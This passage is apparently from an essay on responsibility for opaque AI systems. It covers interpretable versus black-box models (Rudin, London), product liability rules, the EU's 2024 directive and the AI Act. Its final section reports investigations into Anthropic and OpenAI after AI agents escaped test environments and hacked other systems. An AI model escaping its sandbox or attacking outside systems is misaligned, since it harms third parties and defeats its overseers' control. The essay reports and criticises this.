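The opposing argument is that the duty applies to the choice to deploy. On this view, an engineer must either predict the harm well enough or not release the network, and an engineer who can't predict the harm can still decline to release it. Similarly, someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, but they shouldn't take a job as a lifeguard.

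The first argument is sound, but it removes only the duty to predict individual answers. To have good grounds for believing a network is safe, an engineer must know what kinds of harm are possible and roughly how often they will happen, which is often feasible. People can also foresee more as they gain experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than expected. Worms were new, and one commentator asked whether the programmer had really been negligent. Nobody would accept that novelty as an excuse today. Even then, knowing so little about worms was a reason to try one on an isolated network first.

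The second argument goes too far if it means that engineers should withhold every system they can't fully predict. If the lung-cancer classifier were withheld, for instance, patients in places without a pathologist could get a worse diagnosis or none. An engineer therefore has to compare the risks of releasing a system with what will happen without it.

"A higher burden of proof" most reasonably means that the engineer needs more evidence to show that an opaque system meets the same standard of safety as a readable one, because one source of evidence, reading the program, is missing. It could also mean that an opaque system must fail less often than a readable one, but that is hard to justify, since a patient is no better off for being harmed by a program that someone can read.

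Suppose the standard is fewer than one serious error per 1,000 patients. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without an error would support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the system meets this standard for patients as a whole. If doctors also want that assurance for each of 20 medical conditions, they need 3,000 error-free cases of each, or 60,000 in total if no patient has more than one of the conditions. With a readable model, they could look at how it treats each condition and concentrate the testing on the conditions it seems to handle wrongly. An engineer with an opaque network has to run more of the tests, restrict the network to the conditions already tested, or withhold it.

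British workplace law combines the two arguments. The Health and Safety Executive starts from the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it, and it applies the same law to every technology. If a use of AI affects health and safety at work, the law requires a risk assessment and controls that reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under this wording, nobody has to do the impossible, but they must still assess the risk.

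### Must an engineer prefer a readable model?

If a readable model would do the job equally well, choosing an opaque one means taking on a harder burden of proof for nothing. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this happens often. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for:

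- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models were about equally accurate. The short model is also harder to use incorrectly, because it has fewer entries to mistype. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

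A computer found the short model by searching for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but for the Florida data it took less than a minute.

COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it, so it is hard to understand more because it is secret than because it is complex. The comparison also uses tables of facts such as age and previous arrests, where simple models tend to do well. Rudin says image models can also be made readable in some ways without losing accuracy, but acknowledges that readability is much harder to define for images.

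Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin concedes that readable models can take more expertise and computing time, and that too broad a rule could drive companies away from useful work. Rudin also concedes that some fields may need a black box, though Rudin had not come across such a field.

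In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring readable models in medicine. London noted that doctors long prescribed aspirin without an explanation of how it worked, and that they have used lithium for half a century although how it stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors had learned from experience that these drugs helped. In London's view, carefully testing whether a treatment works matters more than explaining how it works. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

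London also concedes that in structural engineering, where the theory is nearly complete, an explanation is a good reason for trust. London accepts, too, that an opaque medical system should be tested on several data sets and in real clinics, and that doctors should use it only for the tasks on which it has proved accurate. On this view, the pneumonia networks were dangerous only if doctors used them to answer a question they had not been tested on. This is true, but it took a readable rule to show that the doctors' question was different from the one tested.

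Rudin's main proposal applies only where a readable model is equally accurate, and London objects to giving up accuracy, so their positions conflict less than they appear to. They mostly disagree about how often engineers have to choose between accuracy and readability. London's comparison with drugs also supports requiring strong evidence for opaque systems, since drug companies have to run trials, list side effects and keep reporting harm after a drug goes on sale. A network may also need a new trial after it is retrained, because retraining changes it, while a drug's molecule stays the same.

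The choice is hard when a readable model is slightly less accurate. On the heart-disease data, the extracted tree made about 55 mistakes on 303 patients and the network about 47. The tree would match the network if doctors who could read its reasons caught eight more of its mistakes than of the network's, without overruling more correct answers. A trial could measure this. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, add that clinicians may prefer a readable system to a more accurate black box. This gives designers a reason to value readability, because an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. A 2025 review by Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

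An engineer should therefore try a readable model first and record how it performed. Choosing an opaque model is defensible if it is clearly better and the engineer can meet the heavier burden of proof.

### Who has to prove what

Nissenbaum thought that once a court has found someone to pay for a harm, nobody else is liable, but everyone who contributed remains accountable. Liability still matters a great deal to victims, and the main legal rules differ in how they divide the difficulty of proof between victims and defendants.

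| Rule | What the injured person must prove | How opacity affects the case |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | That the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm | It may be impossible to identify the careless step |
| Strict liability for products | That the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm | Carelessness no longer matters, but the defect may be hard to show |
| Strict liability with a development-risk defence | The same | The maker escapes if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

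In a negligence claim, lawyers can use the safety case to see which risks the developers considered and what they did about them. Ryan and colleagues explain that someone who diligently followed good practice has a strong defence. But engineers have not agreed on what good practice is for machine learning, so a developer can't simply point to a standard. It needs its own written record of why it thought the system was safe, because that belief will be hard to justify in court without one.

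Strict liability developed partly because of complicated products. In a 1988 law article quoted on a Stanford University page, L. Nancy Birnbaum wrote that a consumer who knows little about a complex product may find it impossible to trace the negligence behind a defect. Under strict liability, the consumer doesn't have to. Cooper and colleagues want to apply it to machine learning harms to which many people contributed, so that whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, rather than the victim, pays for bad luck. This seems fair even when nobody is to blame, because paying compensation does not mean admitting guilt.

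Proving a defect is still a problem. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a tumour detector is sold as 94 per cent accurate, one missed tumour doesn't show that it is defective. The patient might have to show that it misses far more tumours than its makers stated, or that it fails badly for a certain group of people. The records needed to show this usually belong to the maker or the hospital. In the 1990s, *Liability for Distributed AI* suggested that lawsuits over damage involving AI would meet "insuperable difficulties".

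The maker of an opaque network might invoke the development-risk defence, which covers defects that science could not have revealed at the time. The European directive of 1985 allowed this defence, though member states could exclude it. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice. A maker therefore can't rely on the fact that nobody read the weights if another available method would have exposed the defect. In the pneumonia project, the rule-learning program was such a method.

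### The new European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. The EU revised them partly because evidence about complex technology is hard to gather, and it mentioned AI specifically. The directive entered into force in December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so the old rules will govern many disputes for years.

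Under the new directive, software is a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The injured person normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume some of this in certain circumstances. Chambers' *Defective by Design* describes several of these presumptions:

- A manufacturer that refuses to disclose relevant evidence risks a presumption that its product was defective.
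- An obvious malfunction in normal use also leads to a presumption of a defect.
- If a defective product causes damage of a kind typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the injured person shows they are likely.

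The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The first helps when a company keeps its test records secret, since the company may lose because of it. The last helps when the network is opaque and even full disclosure might give the victim only a file of weights. Suppose a patient with asthma is sent home on the advice of a future network and then dies. The family would not have to find the asthma pattern in the weights. If they showed that proof was excessively difficult and that a defect was likely, for instance because several other asthmatics had died after similar advice, the manufacturer would have to show otherwise. Much will depend on what national courts accept as "likely".

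The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer therefore can't simply reply that the product changed itself, as the lift maker does in Matthias's example. The stranded executive would still get nothing, because the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a missed business deal. The directive keeps the development-risk defence, which member states can still restrict in some circumstances.

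The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so negligence claims still depend on national law.

### Duties under the AI Act and the 2026 inquiries

Liability rules apply after harm, but the EU's AI Act sets duties in advance for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations using a system to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, noticing when something is wrong, and overruling or stopping it. Both articles are closer to the duties to disclose limits and restrict use, and neither requires a full account of the weights.

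These duties are law but do not yet apply. An amendment has postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

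The Commission may soon use them. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, October 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC is relying on an existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so the companies' public statements about their systems could matter as much as how the systems behaved. Neither authority has announced a finding against either company.

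An engineer's duties to forecast hazards and restrict use should begin as soon as a system can affect people outside the laboratory, even if nobody has decided to sell it. In the European case, some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). They may be right about the Act, but the exemption would be a poor rule for engineers, because an agent's attack on a stranger's computer is no less harmful when it happens during a test.
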